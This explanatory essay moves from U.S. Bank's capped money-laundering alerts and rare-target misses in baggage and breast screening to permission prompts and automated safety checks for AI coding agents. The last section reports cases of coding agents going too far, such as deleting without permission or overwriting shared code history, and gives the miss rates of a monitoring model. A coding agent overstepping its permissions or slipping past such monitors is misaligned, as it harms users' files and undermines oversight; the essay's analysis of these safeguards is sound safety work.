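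U.S. Bank stopped its sampling in about April 2012. The employee who wrote the minutes justified this by claiming that most of the suspicious customers found through sampling would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The analysis behind this claim was based on a small sample, fewer than half of whom did so, and it ignored how long those customers would wait for a review. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the main reason was that the sampling kept finding suspicious activity that the bank didn't have the staff to investigate. The employee left this out partly because he knew the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask for the minutes and would disapprove.

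Even without money for new investigators, the bank had good reason to continue the tests. They showed where investigators would find the most per hour, so the bank could have used them to decide how to divide its existing investigators' time between Security Blanket and the Queries.

### The look-back and the penalties

In 2015 the OCC ordered the bank to fix its monitoring, and the bank reviewed old transactions, mostly in six-month blocks. The review produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. According to FinCEN's breakdown, the review covered more than the alert caps.

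| Subject of the review | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | 987 | over $220 million |
| Queries, in a later review | 541 | over $90 million |
| Money transfers at branches | 431 | over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash services | 162 | over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the first two rows to suppressed alerts, although the second review covered September 2015 to February 2016, after the bank had removed its caps. Those two rows account for 72% of the late reports but less than half of the money. The money transfers went unflagged for a different reason. The bank let people without accounts send money through Western Union at its branches but never put those transfers into SearchSpace, so no threshold could have flagged them.

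The look-back also covered only a fraction of the years in which the caps applied. FinCEN concluded that searching the rest would have found many more unreported cases.

In February 2018 the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to pay $528 million, including a $75 million penalty from the OCC. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York filed two felony charges but deferred prosecution for two years, and agreed to seek dismissal if the company kept to the agreement (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*). FinCEN's own penalty was $185 million, but it accepted $70 million on top of the parent's payment, bringing the total for these cases to $598 million. FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

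Besides the caps, the penalties covered the Western Union transfers, thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions, and the bank's failure to report a large customer, Scott Tucker.

The parties settled, so no court tested the evidence at trial. The parent company agreed that the statement of facts was accurate, including the sampling rates of 30% to 80%. In its settlement with the Treasury, the bank admitted the same facts and some others, including the consultant's results and the estimate of up to 6,000 suppressed alerts. The 50% average and the figure of 6,888 are FinCEN's own findings. Claims that appear only in the complaint are allegations.

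### Too few investigators or too many alerts

U.S. Bank interrupted its investigators fairly rarely. It had about 30 of them, so 500 Security Blanket alerts a month came to about 17 each, plus whatever the Queries added. The case is a serious objection to judging a review system by how seldom it interrupts people, because any short-staffed organisation can reach a low rate by raising its threshold, and reviewers can't tell from their own workload that it has done so.

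A low rate didn't guarantee careful review either. In April 2011 SearchSpace flagged cash withdrawals from an account associated with Scott Tucker's brother. An analyst reviewed the account and sent the branch specific questions about the transactions. A branch employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without getting an answer or filing a report. The bank didn't report Tucker until November 2013, after prosecutors had subpoenaed it. A federal court convicted him in 2017 over an illegal lending scheme worth more than $2 billion. Fewer alerts would not have helped, because the trigger had worked and the analyst had asked sensible questions. The analyst needed the authority to keep the case open until somebody answered.

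But removing the caps without adding staff would have overwhelmed the investigators. If the 32 people the bank had in 2012 had tried to review all 57,000 customers on the June 2013 wire report, each would have had about 85 cases per working day, or less than six minutes per case, with no time for other alerts.

Most of the extra alerts would also have been false alarms. The look-back produced 2,121 reports from 24,179 alerts, a precision of about 9%, which is close to that of the refund shop's broad trigger. This figure isn't an industry average, because it comes from one bank and the search included customers and transfers that the bank had never monitored properly.

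The consultant's estimate for Security Blanket is lower still. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept that limit at 1,000 alerts a month from April 2006 to December 2008, instead of cutting it to 500. The higher limit would have allowed up to 16,500 extra alerts, or one report for every 29 alerts. This is hard to reconcile with the 22% in the consultant's sample, although an unexplained account doesn't always lead to a report. If the lower figure is more accurate, the bank's preference for Queries was reasonable, and its worst mistake was capping the Queries as well.

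A limit on alerts per investigator protects investigators' attention, but a limit for the whole bank does so only until the bank grows. It would be better to set the threshold by risk, rank the alerts so that investigators see the worst first, and count the ones they don't reach. Management would then have to hire people, improve the rules or openly accept the backlog. U.S. Bank eventually replaced SearchSpace, spent more than $200 million on its programme and increased its compliance staff by 156%. By 2018, it had 228 employees whose duties included investigating alerts.

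### What regulators now expect

Before the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN had told banks that it considered capping alerts according to staff numbers reckless. Its current proposals focus more on where banks direct their effort. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would let financial institutions move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas and away from a "check-the-box" exercise. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this would be the first rule to expressly require more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. Another firm, Morrison Foerster (2026), reads the proposal as a signal that supervisors should concentrate on significant or systemic failures rather than minor technical ones.

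A bank could use that flexibility to drop a rule that produces only false alarms. Using it to defend what U.S. Bank did would be much harder, because the bank's own tests had shown that the ignored cases were high-risk. The practical effect may also be small. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal keeps the basic structure of the existing requirements, and expresses doubt that banks would allocate their resources very differently.

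The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) published draft guidelines in June 2026, which are summarised in CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026). Firms would have to assess alerts without undue delay and rank them by risk. They could close alerts automatically only if the analysis found no sign of suspicious activity or other significant risk. They would also have to test their monitoring regularly, using evidence such as its past performance and the resulting reports.

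A monthly quota that left the remaining alerts unread would seem to conflict with the first of these requirements. A quota inside the software is harder to catch because it stops alerts from being created, so only testing would reveal it. The Electronic Money Association asked AMLA to define the scope, method and frequency of the data tests it expects. It also warned that checking payments before they go through could produce false positives that delay legitimate ones. The request for detail is fair, though as a trade body the association has an interest in lighter rules. AMLA's consultation closed in September, and CMS expects the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026.

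### Card fraud and what a model learns from its own alerts

Card issuers also work with a limited number of alerts, and researchers account for that limit when they judge fraud models. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) assume that investigators can check only a small number of alerts a day, so they measure a model's precision on those alerts.

Suppose a team can check 100 payments a day. One model puts 20 frauds in its top 100 and another puts 40 there. The second is twice as useful to the team, even if the first is better at ranking the thousands of other payments, because nobody will check those. When the number of alerts is fixed, higher precision also means more frauds caught, which isn't true when an issuer increases precision by raising its alert threshold.

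A fixed limit on alerts is less dangerous in card fraud than in money laundering because cardholders often notice payments they didn't make and complain, so the issuer eventually learns about many of the frauds its model missed. Money launderers have no reason to report themselves, so a bank can't rely on customer complaints to find the laundering it missed.

This difference also affects what a model learns. Developers usually train a fraud model on past payments labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, but investigators label only the payments that the previous model flagged. Suppose criminals make 60 large purchases abroad and 40 small ones near the cardholder's home. The current model flags 50 of the large ones and five of the small ones, and investigators confirm all 55. If the issuer records everything else as legitimate, its data will correctly label most of the large frauds but only one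 in eight of the small ones. A new model trained on those records will greatly underestimate the risk of small local purchases, and may flag even fewer of them.

A new model trained only on the payments that investigators checked would learn little about the ordinary-looking payments that make up most of its work, because the old model had flagged all the checked payments as suspicious. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore train one model on investigators' quick feedback and another on the labels that arrive later, for example when a cardholder disputes a payment, and then combine the results.

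A bank looking for money launderers can't rely on those later labels. If it trained a model on its past reports, customers below an old cap would be labelled innocent, and the new model could reproduce the cap after the bank had abolished it. Reviewing a random selection of unflagged accounts would give the model some examples that the old trigger didn't flag. The selection needs to include accounts with low scores as well as those just under the threshold, because a type of laundering the model hasn't learned to recognise may score close to zero.

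## Rare targets in baggage and breast screening

U.S. Bank's investigators missed suspicious customers because the limits kept those customers out of their queue. Reviewers can also miss harmful cases that they do examine, and this becomes more likely when such cases are rare. Much of the research concerns airport baggage and mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen for cancer. A mammogram reader may see more than a hundred women's images for every one that shows a cancer.

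### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) gave people an artificial baggage-screening task. They had to decide whether a tool was among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*.

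One cause is that people want more evidence before they report a rare target. Signal detection theory, the usual framework for such experiments, separates *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell targets from everything else, from the *criterion*, how suspicious something must look before they report it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

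An invented example shows how a stricter criterion causes misses. Suppose we could score how suspicious each bag looks to a screener. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with weapons average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results for 1,000 bags, ten of them with weapons, if the screener stops every bag that scores above a lenient cut-off of 1.52 or a strict one of 2.48.

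| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Harmless bags stopped, out of 990 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Total mistakes | 64.3 | 9.5 |

The screener is equally good at recognising weapons in both columns, and the miss rates match the 7% and 30% in the 2005 experiment. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should choose the strict cut-off, so the low-prevalence effect is partly a sensible response to the wrong goal. The goal is wrong because it counts a missed weapon and an unnecessary bag search equally, although a missed weapon is far worse. A refund clerk whose manager counts all wrong decisions equally has a similar reason to approve doubtful claims.

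People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as targets become rarer, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer sooner that there is no target. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies of radiologists in which more than a third of missed cancers were in areas the radiologist never looked at directly.

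Some misses come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people who had got used to answering "no target" often pressed the button too quickly, and could catch many of these mistakes when given a chance to correct them. An undo button might therefore help some reviewers. But haste can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in later experiments that forced people to wait before answering.

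Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, almost all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Screeners and radiologists seldom get such immediate feedback, so the effect may be smaller on the job than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, and could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

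The effect can reverse when people classify things instead of searching for them. In some experiments without feedback, people who saw fewer examples of a category began to count milder cases as part of it. A clerk who judges whether a claim is "suspicious" may be doing something closer to this than to searching baggage. As wrong refunds became rarer, the clerk might start to reject claims they would once have accepted.

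### Trained screeners and the rarest items

Training doesn't seem to prevent the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening. The estimate is extrapolated from images chosen for an experiment and doesn't measure any hospital's performance.

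The rarity of each type of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than airport staff, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise. But Mitroff points out that cancer screening is similar, since a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer than cancer itself.

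A good trigger can counteract the low-prevalence effect because it makes harmful cases common in the reviewer's queue. At the refund shop, 41% of the refunds that set off the strict trigger are wrong, so the clerk has reason to expect errors. That rate is close to the 50% at which people in the 2005 experiment missed few targets. But a new type of fraud might appear in the queue only once a month, and the clerk could easily miss it while catching all the familiar types.

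### Bursts of frequent targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways that Wolfe and other researchers later tried to reduce the effect, such as having people search in pairs or forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, which was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. The bursts also caused more false alarms, as a looser criterion would.

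Other remedies have worked poorly or would be impractical. Asking people to pick the object that looks most like a target removed the effect, but at an airport this would flag an object in every bag. When researchers then also asked whether the object really was a target, the effect came back. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones, but prevalence still influenced their searches more than reward did.

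In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra targets have to come in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Some students also got a burst of 50 extra displays, half with a T, and others got 50 extra displays containing a T, scattered among the ordinary ones. Only the extra displays came with feedback. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays by a similar amount, and neither noticeably increased false alarms.

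In the second experiment, students searched for a T and an O, and the researchers varied which letter appeared in the extra displays. But when every extra display contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter and not the other one.

Eye tracking in a third experiment helped explain this. Detection rose from 68% to 76% when the researchers added the extra displays, but students did not inspect more shapes before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been shown most often. A shop that tested its clerk only with planted refunds larger than the original payment might likewise teach the clerk to check amounts and ignore forged receipts.

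### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports already mix extra targets into real work. A *threat image projection* system inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and the screener has to decide whether to stop the bag. If the screener spots the threat, a message explains that it was a test. Regulations in many countries require such systems, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

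The main measure is the share of projected threats that each screener detects. The airport could not calculate this share from real threats, because a screener might work for years without seeing a bomb, and nobody would know about any bombs that got through. According to Becker and colleagues, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

The evidence that projected threats keep detection high is mostly indirect. Becker and colleagues present this as a possibility supported by their results, but their participants were students searching for letters, and the targets were far more common than real weapons are in luggage. In the breast-screening task in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting targets did no better than having two people read each image. There is therefore a stronger case for using projected threats to measure detection than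 to improve it.

A projected image tests only part of a screener's job. A physical object hidden in a bag also tests whether staff open the bag and recognise what is inside. In one undercover operation, airport screeners failed to detect more than 70% of mock guns, knives and explosives, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024).

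Planted threats use up some of the screener's review capacity and keep passengers waiting. Riz à Porta and colleagues describe visual flaws and implausible scenarios in some of them, which could let screeners recognise a test without recognising the threat. A screener who stops a real weapon might also assume at first that it is another test, so the system has to reveal its own images quickly and reliably.

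### When a planted test case measures attention

A *planted test case* is a harmful-looking case that an organisation inserts to see whether reviewers catch it. Reviewers' catch rate on planted cases is a valid estimate of their catch rate on real harmful cases only if they can't tell the two apart and both are equally hard to judge. If the refund shop's test claims all came from accounts created that morning, the clerk could catch every one by checking the account date and still approve real fraud.

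The planted cases should also cover the types of harm the shop worries about, including rare ones, and the shop should report results separately for each type. A clerk who catches 95% of inflated amounts and 20% of forged receipts would score 80% on a test with four inflated amounts for every forged receipt. If most real fraud involved forged receipts, that score would greatly overstate how much fraud the clerk catches. The cases must also arrive through the usual queue throughout the shift, because results from Monday morning may not hold late on Friday.

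Small tests give very uncertain results. If the clerk catches 8 of 10 planted refunds, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If the clerk catches 32 of 40, it narrows to 64% to 91%. The shop could reach 40 in four working weeks by adding two planted refunds a day to the strict trigger's 85 interrupts, which would increase the clerk's work by 2%. Forty planted refunds would be enough to detect ritual review, but not to tell a good clerk from a very good one.

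Planting threats frequently also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. If real weapons appear in one bag in a million and the system projects a threat into one in 50, screeners see a target in about 2% of bags. The measured detection rate then applies to real weapons only while the airport keeps projecting threats that often. If the airport stopped after a good result, it could expect detection to get worse.

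The estimate covers only cases that reach a reviewer, not the 15 wrong refunds a day that never set off the strict trigger. To test the trigger as well, the shop would have to submit test claims at the start of the process and count how many reach the clerk. It would also need a reliable way to cancel the test claims before any are paid.

### How attention changes over time

Reviewers might also miss cases because they have been working too long. During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then studied this by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock-like hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*, and the researchers recommended limiting shifts on such tasks to 30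 minutes.

The low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement, though the two are easy to confuse because vigilance experiments also use rare signals. The low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, so more frequent breaks would not fix it. A screener who has just had a break can still miss a weapon because weapons are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes another difference. In vigilance experiments the signal is brief, so an observer who looks away can miss it, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Refund claims and most other approval requests are more like mammograms in this way.

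Mackworth's results influenced regulations, which limit continuous baggage screening to between 20 and 30 minutes and call for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening. Yet Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that only four of 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database measured it in real work. At an international airport, screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many projected threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes, but detection fell over time when bags arrived at a high rate.

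### Reading mammograms in the opposite order

In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women. If attention fades during a batch and both readers follow the same order, both will be least attentive to the women at the end. Reversing the order for one reader should then increase the number of cancers found, because the women one reader sees last would be the first the other sees.

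*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial at 46 screening centres with 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to have its second reading in the same order as the first or in the opposite order. The trial covered almost 1.2 million women, enough to detect a difference of about one cancer per 2,000 women.

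| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Between the first and the 40th woman in a batch, the share of women individual readers wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, so they raised fewer false alarms. Their chance of detecting a cancer stayed almost the same.

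The trial had three weaknesses. Readers did not follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group. At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might hide a lapse of attention, although the results were similar at the other 16. A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for much fatigue to develop.

In the 2024 follow-up, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used the trial's records to study longer sessions, because readers often worked through several batches without a break. They also counted cancers that caused symptoms within three years, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The share of cancers detected did not measurably change over the course of up to 200 women in a row, which took most readers more than two hours. The recall rate fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average time per woman fell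 from 74 seconds to 55.

The most likely explanation is that readers adopt a stricter criterion for recall, as in the low-prevalence effect. English readers may recall women on such slight evidence that a somewhat stricter criterion mainly reduces recalls of women without cancer. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar fall in false alarms but also a small fall in detection, about 5% over the first 100 women. Readers in both countries may be becoming stricter, with different effects on detection because they start from different criteria.

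These results count against any rule that assumes reviewers get worse after a fixed number of cases, and against using simulations such as Turan's without fitting them to real reviewers. They also make the warning signs that Mitchell and colleagues suggest harder to interpret. The mammogram readers spent less and less time per case and disagreed with the default of "no recall" less often, which looks a lot like ritual review, and only the cancer records showed that they were still looking for cancers.

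But the results don't justify giving reviewers as many cases as possible. Mammogram readers in England must read at least 5,000 women's images a year and have regular checks on their performance. They work at their own pace and can take a break when they feel tired, so some of them may have stopped before their accuracy fell. An operator in an alarm flood or a clerk who must clear a queue by five o'clock can't do that. The analysis of long sessions was also observational, since nobody assigned readers to work for two hours.

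### One reader or two in the MASAI trial

Sweden also uses two readers for each mammogram. Researchers in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could select the mammograms that needed both. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

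Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups in equal proportions, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That implies about 12% of examinations went to two readers, if every lower-scoring examination had exactly one reading.

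Detection also rose. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening misses fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

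| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

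The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI-supported method "non-inferior" if they could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly passed. The trial was too small to show that AI support reduces interval cancers, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in a passage that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes.

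The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but harder to interpret. The first figure is roughly 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), and the second is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If some of those would never have caused symptoms, the percentage overstates the benefit to patients. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks on the images together, so it can't show which of them helped radiologists find more cancers.

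### What MASAI shows about unread cases

MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can reduce the number of readers per case without making screening measurably worse. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload. But a radiologist still read every examination. At the refund shop, the same arrangement would have one clerk check each low-scoring refund and two check each high-scoring one. Exception-based review goes further and leaves the low-scoring refunds unchecked.

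Norwegian data suggest how many cancers radiologists might miss if they stopped reading examinations with low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* scored past examinations with the version of the software used in MASAI and with a newer one. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% and the newer one to 93.5%. If radiologists had read only the examinations with the top score, they would have missed about one in eight of these cancers with the older version and about one in fifteen with the newer one.

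Applying the older version's figure to MASAI gives a rough estimate of 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women with scores of 1 to 9. If no radiologist had read those examinations and all of these cancers had caused symptoms before the next screening, the rate of interval cancers would have risen from 1.55 to about 2.4 per 1,000, well above the control group's 1.76. The true increase would probably be smaller, because some of the cancers would take longer to cause symptoms. The share might also differ in Sweden, because the Norwegian radiologists read their images without this software.

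The same figures suggest that radiologists found cancer in about one in 20 examinations with the top risk score, compared with about one in 1,100 of the others. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be strongest among the examinations that only one person reads. The overall results show that any such effect did not make the system noticeably worse, but they can't show how carefully radiologists read the low-scoring images.

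Radiologists also miss some cancers. In the Norwegian data, the older version of the software had given its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening. The software can therefore flag some cancers that radiologists miss, and radiologists find some that it scores low. This helps explain how AI support could increase detection with fewer readings, and it is a reason to be cautious about removing either the software or the radiologists.

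*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that comes closer to testing the removal of people. AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer (95% confidence interval 7% fewer to 4% more). The trial used a paired design, comparing different readings of the same images, so radiologists still read the images that the AI judged. It compared how many cancers each arrangement would flag, but did not test what happens to women whose images nobody reads.

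A direct test would randomly assign low-scoring examinations to one reader or none and count interval cancers in both groups. It would need a very large number of women because so few of those with low scores have cancer. The refund shop could check a random sample of paid refunds much more easily, since staff can trace a wrong refund within days and the mistake costs only money.

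## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

People who use AI coding agents have to review the agent's actions while doing other work, unlike radiologists, who read mammograms as their main task. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer with the user's access rights. Most of its commands are harmless, such as running a project's tests, but a wrong one can delete files or publish private data. The agent's software therefore stops before certain actions, shows the user the command and waits for approval.

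According to Anthropic, developers may get dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced automated checks that replace most of them. To support the change, Anthropic cites an experiment in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

### From prompts to no checks at all

Coding agents differ in which actions need the user's approval. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a looser preset for its agent, Codex. Under this preset, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network.

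| Arrangement | What runs without a prompt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Little beyond reading files | People stop reading the prompts |
| Allow-list | Commands that match the user's rules | Broad rules allow almost anything |
| Sandbox | Anything within set limits on files and network access | Blocks some legitimate work and doesn't protect files inside the limits |
| Automated check | Whatever a second model judges to be safe | The model sometimes misjudges |
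| No checks | Everything | Nothing stops a mistake |

An allow-list works well when its rules are narrow, such as one that allows only a code formatter. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" is far broader, because Python can run any script, including one the agent has just written. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules almost as broad. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowed every command starting with "python".

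A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, so it works even if nobody is paying attention. But in 41 of its 290 reports, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found sandboxes that blocked legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, while leaving the files inside unprotected. Some agents then offer to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, which brings the prompts back.

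Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A fair assessment of automated checks therefore has to compare them with no checks as well as with manual approval.

### How an automated check decides

In March 2026, Anthropic described Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Reading files needs no review, and neither does editing files in the project folder, because developers can usually undo those edits with version control. The second model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

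That model works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons more carefully and can overrule the first. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, for example by deleting something without permission.

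| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss, on average, fewer than one dangerous action. Adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless actions blocked to about 40 but increase the number of dangerous actions missed to one or two. That seems a reasonable trade-off for software that people use all day, unless a missed action does serious harm, such as deleting a company's customer database.

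The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Like U.S. Bank's reports, they include only problems that somebody noticed, so the check could miss less noticeable problems more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might then try to overwrite the shared history of those changes, which the user never mentioned. Because the check can only infer what the user meant, prompts could be most useful for asking about the user's intention, such as "Did you also want me to overwrite the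 history?"

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic published its main comparison of people and the automated check on 7 August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they thought it was a coding study and did not know it was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never caused anything dangerous to run. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check.

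The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands were blocked by both, by only the testers, by only the check, and by neither.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
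| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 5% of the commands that the check missed, but 15% of those it caught. Some of the same commands therefore seem to have been hard for both people and software to catch, so a human approver would have added very little protection in this test.

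Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's results stayed the same throughout.

This decline fits approval fatigue and the habituation researchers have measured with repeated browser warnings. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts without reading may have reached the 50th prompt sooner, which would make the late group look worse even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of each planted command, which would have reduced this problem.

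Even testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which is more worrying than the apparent decline in refusals. If the decline is real, limiting prompts per session might keep the refusal rate at 17% instead of 5%, but that would still be a poor safeguard. The testers probably brought habits from other software, and the early prompts were also mostly routine, so the study doesn't show how people would respond if prompts were rare and usually justified.

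### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is easier to sell if it interrupts people less. The company reports that users of auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. It commissioned the comparison and chose how to present it, though it used an outside vendor for the testers and published the counts as well as the percentages.

The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and may have wanted mainly to finish the task. A developer might be more careful with a command to delete their own company's database. The testers also lacked the main advantage of a real user, who knows what they asked for and which files matter. A study on unfamiliar code can't measure how much that knowledge helps.

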